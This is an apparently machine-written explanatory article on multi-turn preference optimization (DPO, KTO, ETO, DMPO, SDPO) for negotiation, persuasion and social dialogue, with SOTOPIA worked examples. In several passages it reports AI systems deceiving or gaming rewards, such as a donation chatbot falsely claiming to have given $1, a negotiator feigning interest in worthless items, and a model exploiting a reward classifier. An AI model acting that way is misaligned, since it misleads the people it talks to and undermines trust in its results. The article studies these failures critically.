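# Multi-turn preference optimization for social, persuasive and negotiation dialogue

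## What does it mean to train a model on preferences between conversations?

Multi-turn preference optimization trains language models to do better in conversations that have a goal, such as agreeing on a price, changing someone's mind or resolving a quarrel. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Training changes the probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers used to compute them. In preference optimization, a person or another program compares two replies, or two whole conversations, that start from the same point and marks one as better. Training on these comparisons, called preference pairs, makes the model more likely to produce the better one. "Multi-turn" means that the training covers several exchanges instead of a single answer.

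Researchers developed preference optimization on single answers, and most of its vocabulary comes from that work. Conversation adds a difficulty because a good move often doesn't look good when the speaker makes it.

### Why the result comes late

In a negotiation, the effect of an early message can be measured only when the conversation ends. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) explains its test environment with the example of a man selling an antique chair on his patio for $100. A passer-by wants it for $80, the seller wants at least $90, and neither knows the other's figure. The buyer could open with a compliment, a question about the wobbly leg or an offer of $60. The low offer might bring the price down, or it might end the talk immediately. Similarly, when a volunteer asks a stranger for a donation, the effect of an early question about the stranger's children can't be measured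 until the stranger gives or refuses. The same is true of quarrels. In a role-play from *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Amara has hurt Mia in an argument and wants to repair the friendship, while Mia hesitates. If Amara opens with an apology, it may achieve nothing until she has listened for a while.

A mistake in a conversation may not show until later turns. Zhou and colleagues had people and GPT-4, the best of the models they tested, play the buyer of a phone on sale for $650, with a target price of $454. GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering exactly $454, and the haggling that followed pushed the price above its target. Human players opened at $400 and often settled below $454. These transcripts are hand-picked, so they don't show how common the error is. But the $454 offer is polite, clear and relevant, and a rater who saw only that line would find little wrong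 with it. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) make the general point that success in goal-driven dialogue often depends on good play across several turns, so a method that corrects one turn at a time can miss it.

### Starting from imitation

Training usually begins with behavioural cloning, in which a model learns to imitate an expert. Ma and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo as the expert and had it act out 100 scenarios, each with ten pairs of characters, in conversations with itself and with GPT-4o. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on the transcripts. This training raises the probability of what the expert said at each point, given everything that came before.

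Behavioural cloning can improve how a model converses. Ma and colleagues observed that weaker models tended to repeat their demands stubbornly, and that the cloned model communicated more. But its average score for reaching its goal against GPT-4o fell from 7.70 to 7.53 out of 10, which they attributed to the model becoming easier to persuade. The drop is small and comes from a single test run, so that explanation is closer to a guess. Jiang and colleagues call behavioural cloning "inherently static" because the model copies fixed demonstrations. The deeper limit is that the transcripts don't mark which moves worked and include no bad moves labelled as bad.

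### The DPO loss for a single reply

Comparisons supply that missing information, and they are often easier to collect than expert examples (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). The older way of using them, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes several stages. Engineers first train the model on good examples. They then fit a reward model, which predicts how a judge would score a reply, and use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted score. During that last stage, they penalise the model for straying from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. Without the penalty, the model can drift into text that the reward model scores inaccurately, or keep repeating a few high-scoring answers.

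Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. It starts from a known result: for any reward $r$, the model that best balances reward against drift has the form

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is a reply, $\beta$ is the price of drifting, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

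$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

So the reward of a reply equals, up to a constant, how far the model has moved its probability away from the reference model's. The trouble is $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible reply and is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues get round it with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for choices from 1952, in which the chance that a judge prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both replies answer the same $x$, so $Z(x)$ drops out of the difference. (It does not drop out so easily once two conversations have run apart for several turns.) What remains is the DPO loss, the number that training tries to make small:

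$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)]\big), \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

- $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and the rejected reply, "w" for win and "l" for lose.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability it gives to reply $y$ after conversation $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, which never changes.
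- $d(y)$ is the log-ratio: the natural logarithm of the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives to the same reply. It is positive if training has made the reply likelier and negative if training has made it less likely.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

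The full loss averages this over all pairs in the dataset. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the loss still constrains drift, through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, even though it no longer uses reinforcement learning.

In the chair negotiation, the seller has come down to $95. The preferred reply is "That leg needs fixing, so I could do $75 and take it away today", and the rejected one is "Fine, $95." Before training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that after some training the preferred reply has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −3. The preferred reply is then about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. (Over a thirty-word reply, a factor of 7.4 is about 7% a word.) The gap between the log-ratios is 2 − (−3) =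 5. Multiplying by $\beta$ = 0.1 gives 0.5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474.

The loss has fallen, but training still raises the probability of the haggling reply and lowers the probability of "Fine, $95." The strength of this push is $\beta$ times one minus 0.622, or 0.038, down from 0.050 at the start. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be 0.974 and the push 0.062. Training therefore corrects the model more on pairs it ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

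A small $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues and the setting in Ma and colleagues, the gap has to reach about 46 before the loss drops to 0.01; at $\beta$ = 1, a gap of 4.6 is enough. The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall while both replies become less likely, provided the rejected reply's log-probability falls faster.

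The original DPO experiments covered film reviews, summaries and single replies to a person's message. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's output beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for reinforcement learning with a reward model. The models had at most 6 billion parameters. The dialogue data consisted of 170,000 transcripts, each ending in two alternative replies. Training compared only those replies and treated everything before them as context. Ma and colleagues formulate DPO for social dialogue in the same way. Their $x$ contains the speaker's character, the speaker's private goal and the history up to one faulty turn, and the pair is two versions of that turn.

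### When there are no pairs

Outside the laboratory, pairs are scarce. A customer who has just haggled with a chatbot may click thumbs down, but nobody reruns the conversation to give them a second one to compare. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for this kind of feedback. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people weigh outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point. With default settings, the loss for a reply labelled good is

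$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta(d - z_0)\big)$$

and for a reply labelled bad the two terms in the inner bracket swap places. Here $d$ is the log-ratio from before, and $z_0$ is the average log-ratio over the replies the model itself would now give, a measure of its total drift. A good reply with $d$ = 2 and $z_0$ = 1 has a loss of 0.475 at $\beta$ = 0.1. If the model has drifted so much in general that $z_0$ is also 2, the loss is 0.5, no better than before training. Progress has to come from whatever makes the good replies good.

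When Ethayarajh and colleagues split ordinary preference pairs into separate good and bad examples, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Using KTO instead of DPO raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 40.0 to 53.5. On one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO remained competitive with DPO even after they discarded 90% of the good examples. They still conclude that no one loss is best everywhere. These results all concern single answers, but two features of KTO matter for conversation. First, scores can easily be converted into labels by calling everything above some threshold good. Second, examples whose log-ratio is already extreme hardly affect the update, which protects the model from wrong labels but can also keep it from learning the hard cases.

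In online reinforcement learning, the current model generates a batch of new conversations, receives a reward for each, and is updated before generating the next batch, so training doesn't need a stored set of labelled conversations. In the version Jiang and colleagues use, each speaker receives a single numerical reward, only when the conversation ends, and the algorithm then has to spread that reward over the preceding turns.

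### SOTOPIA, a place to practise

All these methods need conversations and a way to grade them. Much of the work on social skills gets both from SOTOPIA, which Zhou and colleagues built from 90 scenarios and 40 invented characters, each with a job, a personality, a way of making decisions and a secret. In the chair sale, two language models each receive the shared scene, a character to play and that character's goal. Characters who are friends also see each other's profiles, except for the secrets, while strangers see none of this. The characters take turns, and at each turn a character can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns.

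A model judge, GPT-4 in the original, then uses a written rubric to give each character in the transcript a whole-number score, with reasons, on each of seven dimensions. The chair examples below are illustrations.

| Dimension | Range | What the score measures | In the chair sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | How far the character got what it wanted | The buyer pays $85 instead of $80 |
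| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the character | A timid character turns bully for no reason |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained | The buyer learns how old the chair is |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Ties and reputation, better or worse | The two part on good terms |
| Financial and material benefit | −5 to 5 | Money or goods gained or lost | The seller gets $5 more than he hoped |
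| Secret-keeping | −10 to 0 | Secrets or hidden intentions given away | The buyer lets slip that he would pay $100 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Norms or laws broken | The seller passes off a copy as an antique |

Scores for secret-keeping and social rules cannot exceed zero because Zhou and colleagues treat good conduct there as the baseline. The overall score is the unweighted average of the seven scores, so its maximum is 40/7, or about 5.7. GPT-4 averaged 9.28 for believability and 7.62 for its goal, but −0.14 for secrets and −0.07 for social rules. Most of an overall score therefore comes from sounding natural and achieving the goal. A lie that lowers the social rules score by one point and raises the goal score by two still raises the overall score. Later papers have kept the scale but changed the judge; Jiang and colleagues, for example, use GPT-5. As a judge, GPT-4 agrees with human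 raters much more closely about goals than about secrets.

Zhou and colleagues meant SOTOPIA mainly as a test, and warned that models that learn to persuade might learn to manipulate. But they also suggested that the automatic scores could one day serve as rewards. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) did this, using GPT-4's ratings as a training signal and human ratings as a check.

Most of the experiments that followed simulate conversations, score them, pair them, train on the pairs and test the result. The procedure of Ma and colleagues is typical. Their cloned model talks to itself and to GPT-4o in 310 training scenarios. Conversations that score below 7 on the goal become candidates for the losing side of a pair. GPT-4o picks out a turn where the model went wrong, and the model replays the conversation from that point five times. If the best replay outscores the original, the two form a pair; if not,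 the original is discarded. The trained model is then tested on the 90 SOTOPIA scenarios, which it has not seen before, with itself, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as partners. GPT-4o therefore acts as partner, scorer and error-finder, and no human takes part in any of the conversations.

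## What makes one conversation better than another?

Building a preference pair requires deciding what makes one conversation better than another, and reasonable people can disagree about that even in a negotiation over an antique chair.

Suppose the seller of the chair would take anything from $60 upwards and the buyer would pay anything up to $100. Neither knows the other's limit, and the asking price is $110. The talk could go three ways:

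- Conversation A: the seller says that another buyer is coming at five o'clock with $90 in cash. No such buyer exists. The buyer on the patio hurries and pays $95.
- Conversation B: the seller admits that one leg wobbles, says nothing false, and the two settle on $80.
- Conversation C: the seller says nothing false but refuses to go below $110, and the buyer goes home.

### What each side gains

Economists call the two limits reservation prices. A person's reservation price is the worst price they would accept rather than walk away, so it depends on their alternatives. A buyer who knows of an equally good chair across town for $85 won't pay $100 for this one. A deal makes sense for both sides only if the buyer's reservation price is at least as high as the seller's. The difference, here $40, is the surplus, and the price determines how it is split. At a price of *p* dollars, the seller gains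 *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*. If they don't agree, neither gains anything. The seller gains $35 and the buyer $5 in A, while each gains $20 in B.

The seller's own gain puts A first and the buyer's gain puts B first. Joint value, the sum of the two gains, doesn't separate them, because the price cancels out:

$$(p-60)+(100-p)=40$$

Haggling over price alone only moves money from one side to the other, so joint value begins to matter when the buyer and seller also negotiate something else. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, paid people to play buyers and sellers of real items from the classified-ads site Craigslist. In one conversation about a television listed at $275, the two settled on $225 with free delivery. If delivering the chair costs the seller $5 in effort and saves the buyer $20, including delivery raises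 the joint surplus from $40 to $55.

The Nash product multiplies the two gains instead of adding them:

$$(p-60)\times(100-p)$$

That gives 35 × 5 = 175 for A, 20 × 20 = 400 for B and 0 for C. John Nash showed in 1950 that the only bargain that meets a few reasonable conditions, such as wasting nothing and treating two sides in identical positions alike, is the one with the largest product. Since the gains here always add up to 40, the product is largest when they are equal, which makes $80 the best price.

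The Nash product penalises A only if the scorer knows the true limits. If the rival buyer had been real, the seller could have sold to them for $90, so the seller's reservation price would have been $90. The surplus would then have been $10, and a price of $95 would have split it evenly. A buyer who believes the story would see the deal in roughly this way. The product also doesn't measure how the price was reached, so a lie that brought it to exactly $80 would still score 400.

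Outside an experiment, hardly anyone knows both limits. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by having agents negotiate with a program whose reservation price they set. They can then calculate the share of the surplus that an agent wins (87.5% for the seller in A, 50% in B) without asking a judge. Some of their negotiations have no surplus at all. If the chair's buyer could pay only $55, C would be the right result, and an agent that closed a deal anyway would have hurt one side. A score that counts deals would still rank that agent above one that made no deal.

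The table sets these standards beside four that need more than arithmetic.

| Standard | Who can measure it, and when | Result for the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's own goal | The seller, at the end | A 35, B 20, C 0 |
| Partner's outcome | The buyer, at the end | B 20, A 5, C 0 |
| Joint value | Someone who knows both limits, at the end | A and B 40, C 0 |
| Nash product | Someone who knows both limits, at the end | B 400, A 175, C 0 |
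| Relationship | The two people, in the weeks that follow | B first; A last if the lie comes out |
| Truthfulness | Someone who knows whether the rival exists | B and C level, A last |
| Change of belief or action | For beliefs, the buyer, before and after; for the purchase, anyone, at the end | A changes a belief most; A and B both end in a sale |
| Later endorsement | The buyer, after learning the facts | B first; A and C open to argument |

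DPO records only which conversation ranks higher, so a win by fifteen dollars and a win by one dollar produce the same pair. Ranking by the seller's gain makes A preferred to B, ranking by the Nash product makes B preferred to A, and ranking by joint value yields no pair. Swapping the winner and the loser in the DPO loss reverses the direction of training, so the model becomes more likely to invent a rival buyer instead of less. Comparing A and C raises a different problem, because all four money measures rank the dishonest conversation that ends in a sale above the honest one that doesn't.

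### Standards that depend on what happens next

The relationship between buyer and seller may look fine at the end of conversation A, because the buyer believes they beat a rival to the chair and goes home pleased. A model judge that scores the transcript at that point is unlikely to mark the seller down. The relationship suffers only if the buyer later learns, perhaps from a neighbour, that nobody else ever asked about the chair.

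Judging truthfulness requires facts to check against, and simulated conversations often lack them. The SOTOPIA chair scenario, for example, doesn't specify whether anyone else wants the chair. If the seller mentions a rival buyer, a model judge has to guess whether the seller is lying or improvising a detail of the scenario, and any penalty under social rules depends on that guess.

Model judges agree with people least on whether characters follow social rules and keep secrets. Zhou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 score the same 200 episodes. For characters played by models, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.71 for goals, 0.62 for financial benefit and 0.56 for relationships, but 0.33 for social rules and 0.22 for secrets, where GPT-4 often gave higher marks than people did. The low correlations may partly reflect how few characters break rules or leak secrets, which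 leaves little variation in the scores. Even so, preference pairs based on the judge's view of honesty would contain a lot of noise.

To measure whether a conversation changed a belief, researchers have to ask the persuadee the same question before and after. Changes in action are easier to observe, since the buyer either pays or doesn't. Neither measure shows whether a good reason or a bad one persuaded the person. For example, the invented rival in A changes the buyer's beliefs more than anything the seller says in B.

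Later endorsement might be the fairest test, but it's the hardest to run. Somebody would have to tell the buyer that the rival never existed and then ask whether the deal was acceptable. The answer could still be ambiguous, because the buyer is $5 better off than without the chair and might accept the purchase while resenting how it came about. With a simulated buyer, the researcher would have to restart the simulation to ask, and the answer would only be a language model's prediction of how a person would feel.

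Outsiders' opinions are easier to collect. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) showed 180 people pairs of bargaining dialogues and asked which was better. They then fitted a score for the buyer that combines the share of the possible gain, how far the price came down from the first offer, and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means always scoring the preferred dialogue above the rejected one, the combined score reached 0.80 and profit alone 0.68. The combined score has an advantage because its weights were fitted to people's choices, but the result makes sense, since someone who wanted a particular camera wouldn't consider a cheaper, different one a success. However, the raters were spectators judging the buyer's performance, and the study didn't collect the seller's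 opinion.

### What researchers have chosen to reward

In *Refine and Imitate*, an early persuasion study that ranked replies, Shi, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a chatbot to ask people for donations to the charity Save the Children. They took recorded conversations between two people and had the model write ten possible replies at each turn. The human persuader's own reply earned a reward of 10. A model reply that used a known persuasion strategy, such as an appeal to emotion, earned 3, an acceptable reply without one earned 2, and a repetitive or inconsistent reply earned −2. Their method, DialGAIL, uses reinforcement learning on single replies rather than DPO, but any two replies with different rewards at the same turn would make a preference pair.

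Donations don't affect the ranking. A human persuader's line earned the full 10 even when the other person gave nothing, as in about 46% of the recorded conversations. Shi and colleagues had first tried rewarding something closer to persuasiveness. An expert marked acceptable replies, a classifier learned to predict the expert's choices, and the model received a reward for replies the classifier picked. The model exploited the classifier's errors and ended up producing stock sentences all the time, so they went back to rewarding what they could check more reliably.

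They did count donations when they tested the finished system on people, who could give up part of their $2 payment. The version with reinforcement learning earned a persuasiveness rating of 2.98 out of 5 and raised an average of $0.53. The version without it was rated lower, at 2.72, but raised more, at $0.62. With 50 people per version, neither difference is reliable. But preference pairs built from the ratings would have steered training towards the version with reinforcement learning, and pairs built from the donations towards the version without it. Some donors praised the chatbot for not being pushy, while others complained that it hadn't pushed hard enough. Other persuasion studies count how many people accept the request, or measure attitude change.

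Conversations that led to donations weren't always truthful either. In one transcript from a simpler version of the system, the user asks whether the chatbot has donated. It claims to have given $1, and the user then decides to give $1 too. This is a success if measured by donations, but the chatbot's claim is false, as in conversation A. Shi and colleagues did tell every user afterwards that they had been talking to a chatbot.

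Work based on SOTOPIA mostly rewards achieving the goal, and usually ranks the relationship second. When Ma and colleagues choose the best of five replays of a faulty conversation, they compare goal scores first and relationship scores second. They focus on these two because GPT-4o's ratings of them are close to people's, so the choice reflects what can be measured well more than what matters in a conversation. They also observe that both scores rose together after training, and infer that their agents weren't getting their way by threats or deception. That follows for threats, which the other character notices, but the inference is much weaker for deception, because a lie that works leaves the relationship score intact.

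Later papers emphasize different dimensions from the same set of seven. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) and *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) focus on the goal and the overall average. Both list the financial score's range as 0 to 10, whereas Zhou and colleagues used −5 to 5, so overall scores may not be comparable between papers. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), which follows characters through many episodes, focuses on the goal and believability on the grounds that the other scores barely vary.

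Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, compared several standards. They trained copies of one small model by reinforcement learning, each on a single dimension, and tested them on SOTOPIA's hardest scenarios. The copy trained on relationships scored 3.61 for relationships and 7.24 for its goal, while the copy trained on goals scored 2.49 and 7.21. A third copy, trained on gaining knowledge, learned the most from its partners and scored 6.93 for its goal. Training on the average of the three rewards raised the goal score to 7.81. The different standards produced different agents, but being pleasant did not lower the agent's goal score, unlike in the chair sale. One likely reason is that most SOTOPIA scenarios are, as Zhou and colleagues say, fundamentally cooperative. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading claim can win a better deal in a negotiation, yet none of the three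 dimensions they reward is meant to penalise one.

### Should an agent serve only its own side?

There is a reasonable case for scoring only the agent's own goal. Someone who hires an agent to sell a chair wants a good price. If the agent works out that the buyer would pay $100 but steers the talk towards $80 because that maximises the Nash product, it gives the buyer $20 that the client could have had. Lawyers and estate agents represent one side, and most people accept this. The standard is also easy to apply because the client knows what they want, whereas joint value and the Nash product depend on a limit that the other side is trying to hide.

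But people accept partisan advocates because the other side can have one too, and because advocates aren't allowed to lie. A sales chatbot may talk to thousands of customers who have no agent of their own, and scoring conversations by the seller's gain doesn't penalize lying. Developers could discard every dishonest conversation and rank the rest by the seller's gain, though honesty is difficult to judge reliably. This filter would eliminate A and leave B ranked above C, but it wouldn't settle what counts as a fair share. If the seller had reached $95 honestly, the advocate's standard would rank that conversation above B, while the Nash product would still put B first.

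Training a model by the selfish standard can also fail to win it more points. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), models and people divided books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each side, and either side could win at most 10 points. One model only imitated human negotiators. Another learned by reinforcement learning to maximise its own points, and simulated how the talk might continue before choosing each message. The second model learned to feign interest in worthless items so that it could "concede" them later, though nobody had designed it to do so. When it reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points, against 6.2 for the imitator. But people agreed to a deal with it only 57.2% of the time, against 76.5% for the imitator. Counting failed negotiations as zero, it averaged 4.6 points and the imitator 4.7, while people averaged 4.2 points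 with it and 5.8 with the imitator. How well the selfish model did still depends on the standard, because the deals it closed were more often efficient, meaning that neither side could have done better without the other doing worse.

He and colleagues got a similar result when they tuned one haggling model separately for its own gain, for fairness and for long conversations, with a reward of −1 whenever the talks failed. The model tuned for long conversations asked more questions and delayed making offers. The model tuned for its own gain insisted on its target price. With people, it closed only 22% of its negotiations, against 68% for the model tuned for fairness and 84% for the version trained only to imitate human hagglers. Its average gain of 1.00, the full target, must cover only closed deals. If each failure counts as −1, it averaged about −0.56 per conversation, against about −0.11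 for the imitator. He and colleagues blame the practice partner, a model that usually gave in when the other side held firm for a few turns, whereas people got annoyed and left.

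## How is DPO extended from one reply to a whole conversation?

DPO compares two replies to the same history. In a conversation a speaker replies several times, and once the first replies differ, the later ones no longer share a history. To extend DPO, researchers have to choose how much of each conversation to compare and how to combine several turns in one loss.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the options with a SOTOPIA task about weekend plans. Isabelle, played by the model in training, wants to persuade her acquaintance Amara to go camping, but Amara finds camping uncomfortable and wants to stay in the city. In one attempt, Isabelle proposes the trip (turn 1), Amara suggests a local park instead (turn 2), Isabelle praises camping and offers a campsite nearby (turn 3), Amara proposes a hotel (turn 4), and Isabelle calls that a great compromise (turn 5). The judge gives Isabelle 2 out of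 10 for achieving her goal.

There are three ways to turn this failure into a preference pair. The turn counts come from Ma and colleagues' diagram, where the losing session has nine turns and a fresh attempt has seven.

| Method | What the pair contains | What both sides share | Isabelle's turns in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Two versions of turn 3 | The scene and turns 1 and 2 | One on each side |
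| ETO and DMPO | Two whole sessions | The scene only | Four preferred, five rejected |
| SDPO | Two versions of turns 3 to 5 | The scene and turns 1 and 2 | Two on each side |

DPO would train on turn 3 alone. In the better version of that turn, Isabelle accepts the park and suggests they might later try one easy night of camping. Amara warms to the idea, and at turn 5 Isabelle offers to look up campsites. That offer helps secure the trip, but a single-turn pair leaves it out. Training on turn 3 doesn't seem to teach the offer indirectly either. When Ma and colleagues trained on the first turn only, the gap in probability between the better and worse versions of the later turns barely changed.

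### The whole conversation as one long reply

The simplest extension treats everything the model says in a conversation as one long reply. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) do this in *Trial and Error* with exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). They designed it for agents that shop online, run science experiments or do household chores in simulation, so a program took the place of the other speaker. The agent first learns by behavioural cloning, then attempts each training task itself. If its attempt and the expert's earn different rewards, the two form a pair. After training on these pairs, the agent can produce new failures for another round.

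Ma and colleagues adapted ETO to SOTOPIA. They kept the losing sessions, had the model start each conversation again from scratch five times, and used the new sessions to form the pairs. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{ETO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} d_t^w - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} d_t^l\right]\right), \qquad d_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t|h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|h_t)$$

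- $t$ numbers the trained speaker's own turns, so Isabelle's turns 1, 3 and 5 are $t$ = 1, 2 and 3.
- $y_t$ is what the speaker says at that turn, and $h_t$ is everything before it: the scene, the character, the private goal and both speakers' earlier words.
- $d_t$ is the log-ratio of that turn.
- $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and the rejected session, and $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of turns the trained speaker takes in each.
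- $\pi_\theta$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ mean the same as in the DPO loss.

The log-probability of a long text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, so the loss adds up the turns with equal weight. Amara's words appear in the histories, but the loss doesn't include their probabilities. If the whole session counts as one reply to the opening instructions, the constant $Z$ depends only on those instructions. Both sessions share them, so $Z$ cancels even if one session is twice as long as the other.

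The disadvantage of ETO is that it treats all of the model's turns in a session as equally good or bad. When training starts, the loss pushes down the log-probability of each of Isabelle's turns in the losing session with a strength of 0.05. If she had opened that session with "Hi Amara, good to see you," the greeting would get the same push as turn 5, where she gives up on camping. In the actual example, the losing session and a new, better one open with almost the same sentence praising a camping trip. The loss lowers the probability of the first opening and raises the probability of the second, although neither had much to do with the result.

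With enough data this should do little lasting harm. If friendly greetings are equally common in winning and losing sessions, the upward and downward pushes largely cancel. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) also reports that DPO can do some credit assignment within a single answer, even though it is trained on only one verdict for the whole text. But Ma and colleagues built only about a thousand pairs for SDPO, and a chance excess of greetings on the losing side would matter more in so small a set.

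Starting from scratch also lets the partner behave differently. If the simulated Amara happens to be more adventurous the second time, Isabelle scores higher without arguing any better, and training still reinforces whatever she said.

### Why the lengths of the two sessions matter

ETO's argument works on whole sessions. If each turn has its own reward instead, applying the DPO formula turn by turn produces a constant $Z(h_t)$ for each history. The two histories differ after turn 3, so the constant for a conversation in which Amara is curious about camping won't cancel against the constant for one in which she wants a hotel.

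Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, replace the many constants with one. DPO penalises a model for changing its replies to a given history. They penalise it for changing its occupancy measure, written $\rho(h,y)$ here, which is the share of all the moments in the model's conversations at which the history is $h$ and the model replies $y$. Since $\rho$ covers every history at once, it needs only one normalising constant, and the reward of a turn becomes

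$$r(h_t,y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\rho^*(h_t,y_t)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(h_t,y_t)} + \beta \log Z$$

where $\rho^*$ belongs to the best model and $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ to the reference model. The Bradley-Terry model compares the total rewards of the two sessions. Each turn contributes one $\beta \log Z$, so the difference between the totals is

$$\beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\log\frac{\rho^*(h_t^w,y_t^w)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(h_t^w,y_t^w)} - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\log\frac{\rho^*(h_t^l,y_t^l)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(h_t^l,y_t^l)}\right] + \beta\,(T_w - T_l)\log Z$$

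If the sessions have the same number of turns, the last term is zero. Otherwise, nobody can calculate it because $Z$ sums over every possible history and reply. In the camping example, $T_w$ is 4 and $T_l$ is 5, so the last term is $-\beta \log Z$. Suppose that $\beta \log Z$ is 0.5 and the part in square brackets, multiplied by $\beta$, is 0.6. The true difference is then 0.1, and the chance that the judge prefers the new session is 53%. A loss that ignores the last term would put that chance at 65%.

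Shi, Yuan and colleagues remove the leftover by dividing each session's total by its length, so that each session contributes exactly one $\beta \log Z$. They also discount later turns by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The result is direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO), whose loss is the ETO loss with a weight on every turn:

$$L_{\text{DMPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \varphi(t,T_w)\, d_t^w - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \varphi(t,T_l)\, d_t^l\right]\right), \qquad \varphi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^{t-1}-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

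The weight is 1 for the first turn and falls with each later turn. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the five turns of the losing session get weights of 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. If $\gamma$ is close to 0, only the first turn counts and DMPO turns into ordinary DPO.

DMPO therefore makes the greeting problem worse in one respect, because a harmless opening line in a losing session gets the strongest push. Dividing by length also assumes a judge who rates a conversation by its average turn, and such a judge could prefer a quick, pleasant exchange to a long negotiation that ends well. Ma and colleagues object that the DMPO paper gives no proof for the division by length.

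Still, length affects training in practice. Shi, Yuan and colleagues trained agents on science experiments using failed attempts full of repeated or meaningless actions. As the failed attempts got longer, the DPO-trained agent got rapidly worse, while the DMPO-trained agent kept performing well. With cleaner failed attempts, DMPO scored 0.701 on shopping tasks against 0.698 for ETO, and 0.724 against 0.685 on familiar kinds of science tasks. The recent *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) trains agents for command-line work with DMPO, on the grounds that plain DPO treats a long sequence as a single step.

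### How SDPO builds a pair

Ma and colleagues' segment-level direct preference optimization (SDPO) handles both the harmless turns and the unequal lengths by choosing which part of each conversation to compare. It builds a pair in six steps.

1. **Find a weak session.** Isabelle's goal score of 2 is below the threshold of 7, so her session is a candidate for the losing side.
2. **Locate the error.** GPT-4o looks for a turn that matters for the goal and leaves room for improvement, either in reaching the goal or in warming up the relationship. In the camping conversation GPT-4o picks turn 3, Isabelle's first reply after Amara disagrees, because the offer of a nearby campsite is unconvincing.
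3. **Replay from that point.** The model keeps turns 1 and 2 and continues the conversation five times. Some randomness in both speakers' replies makes the continuations differ.
4. **Keep the best continuation if it beats the original.** One of Isabelle's replays ends with a goal score of 0 and a relationship score of −1. The best one scores 6 and 3, against 2 and 2 in the original, so it becomes the winning session.
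5. **Pick the decisive segment.** GPT-4o compares the two sessions and selects the part of the winning one that made it better. The segment has to start at the turn where the sessions first differ and end with a turn by the trained speaker. Here it runs from turn 3 to turn 5 and leaves out the goodbyes.
6. **Cut the losing session to match.** The losing segment starts at the same turn and has the same length, so it also covers turns 3 to 5.

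The winning session in this example has a goal score of 6, below the threshold of 7, and it could have been the losing session in another pair. Training on this pair teaches the model that suggesting a one-night trip works better than praising campfires, even if neither conversation is good.

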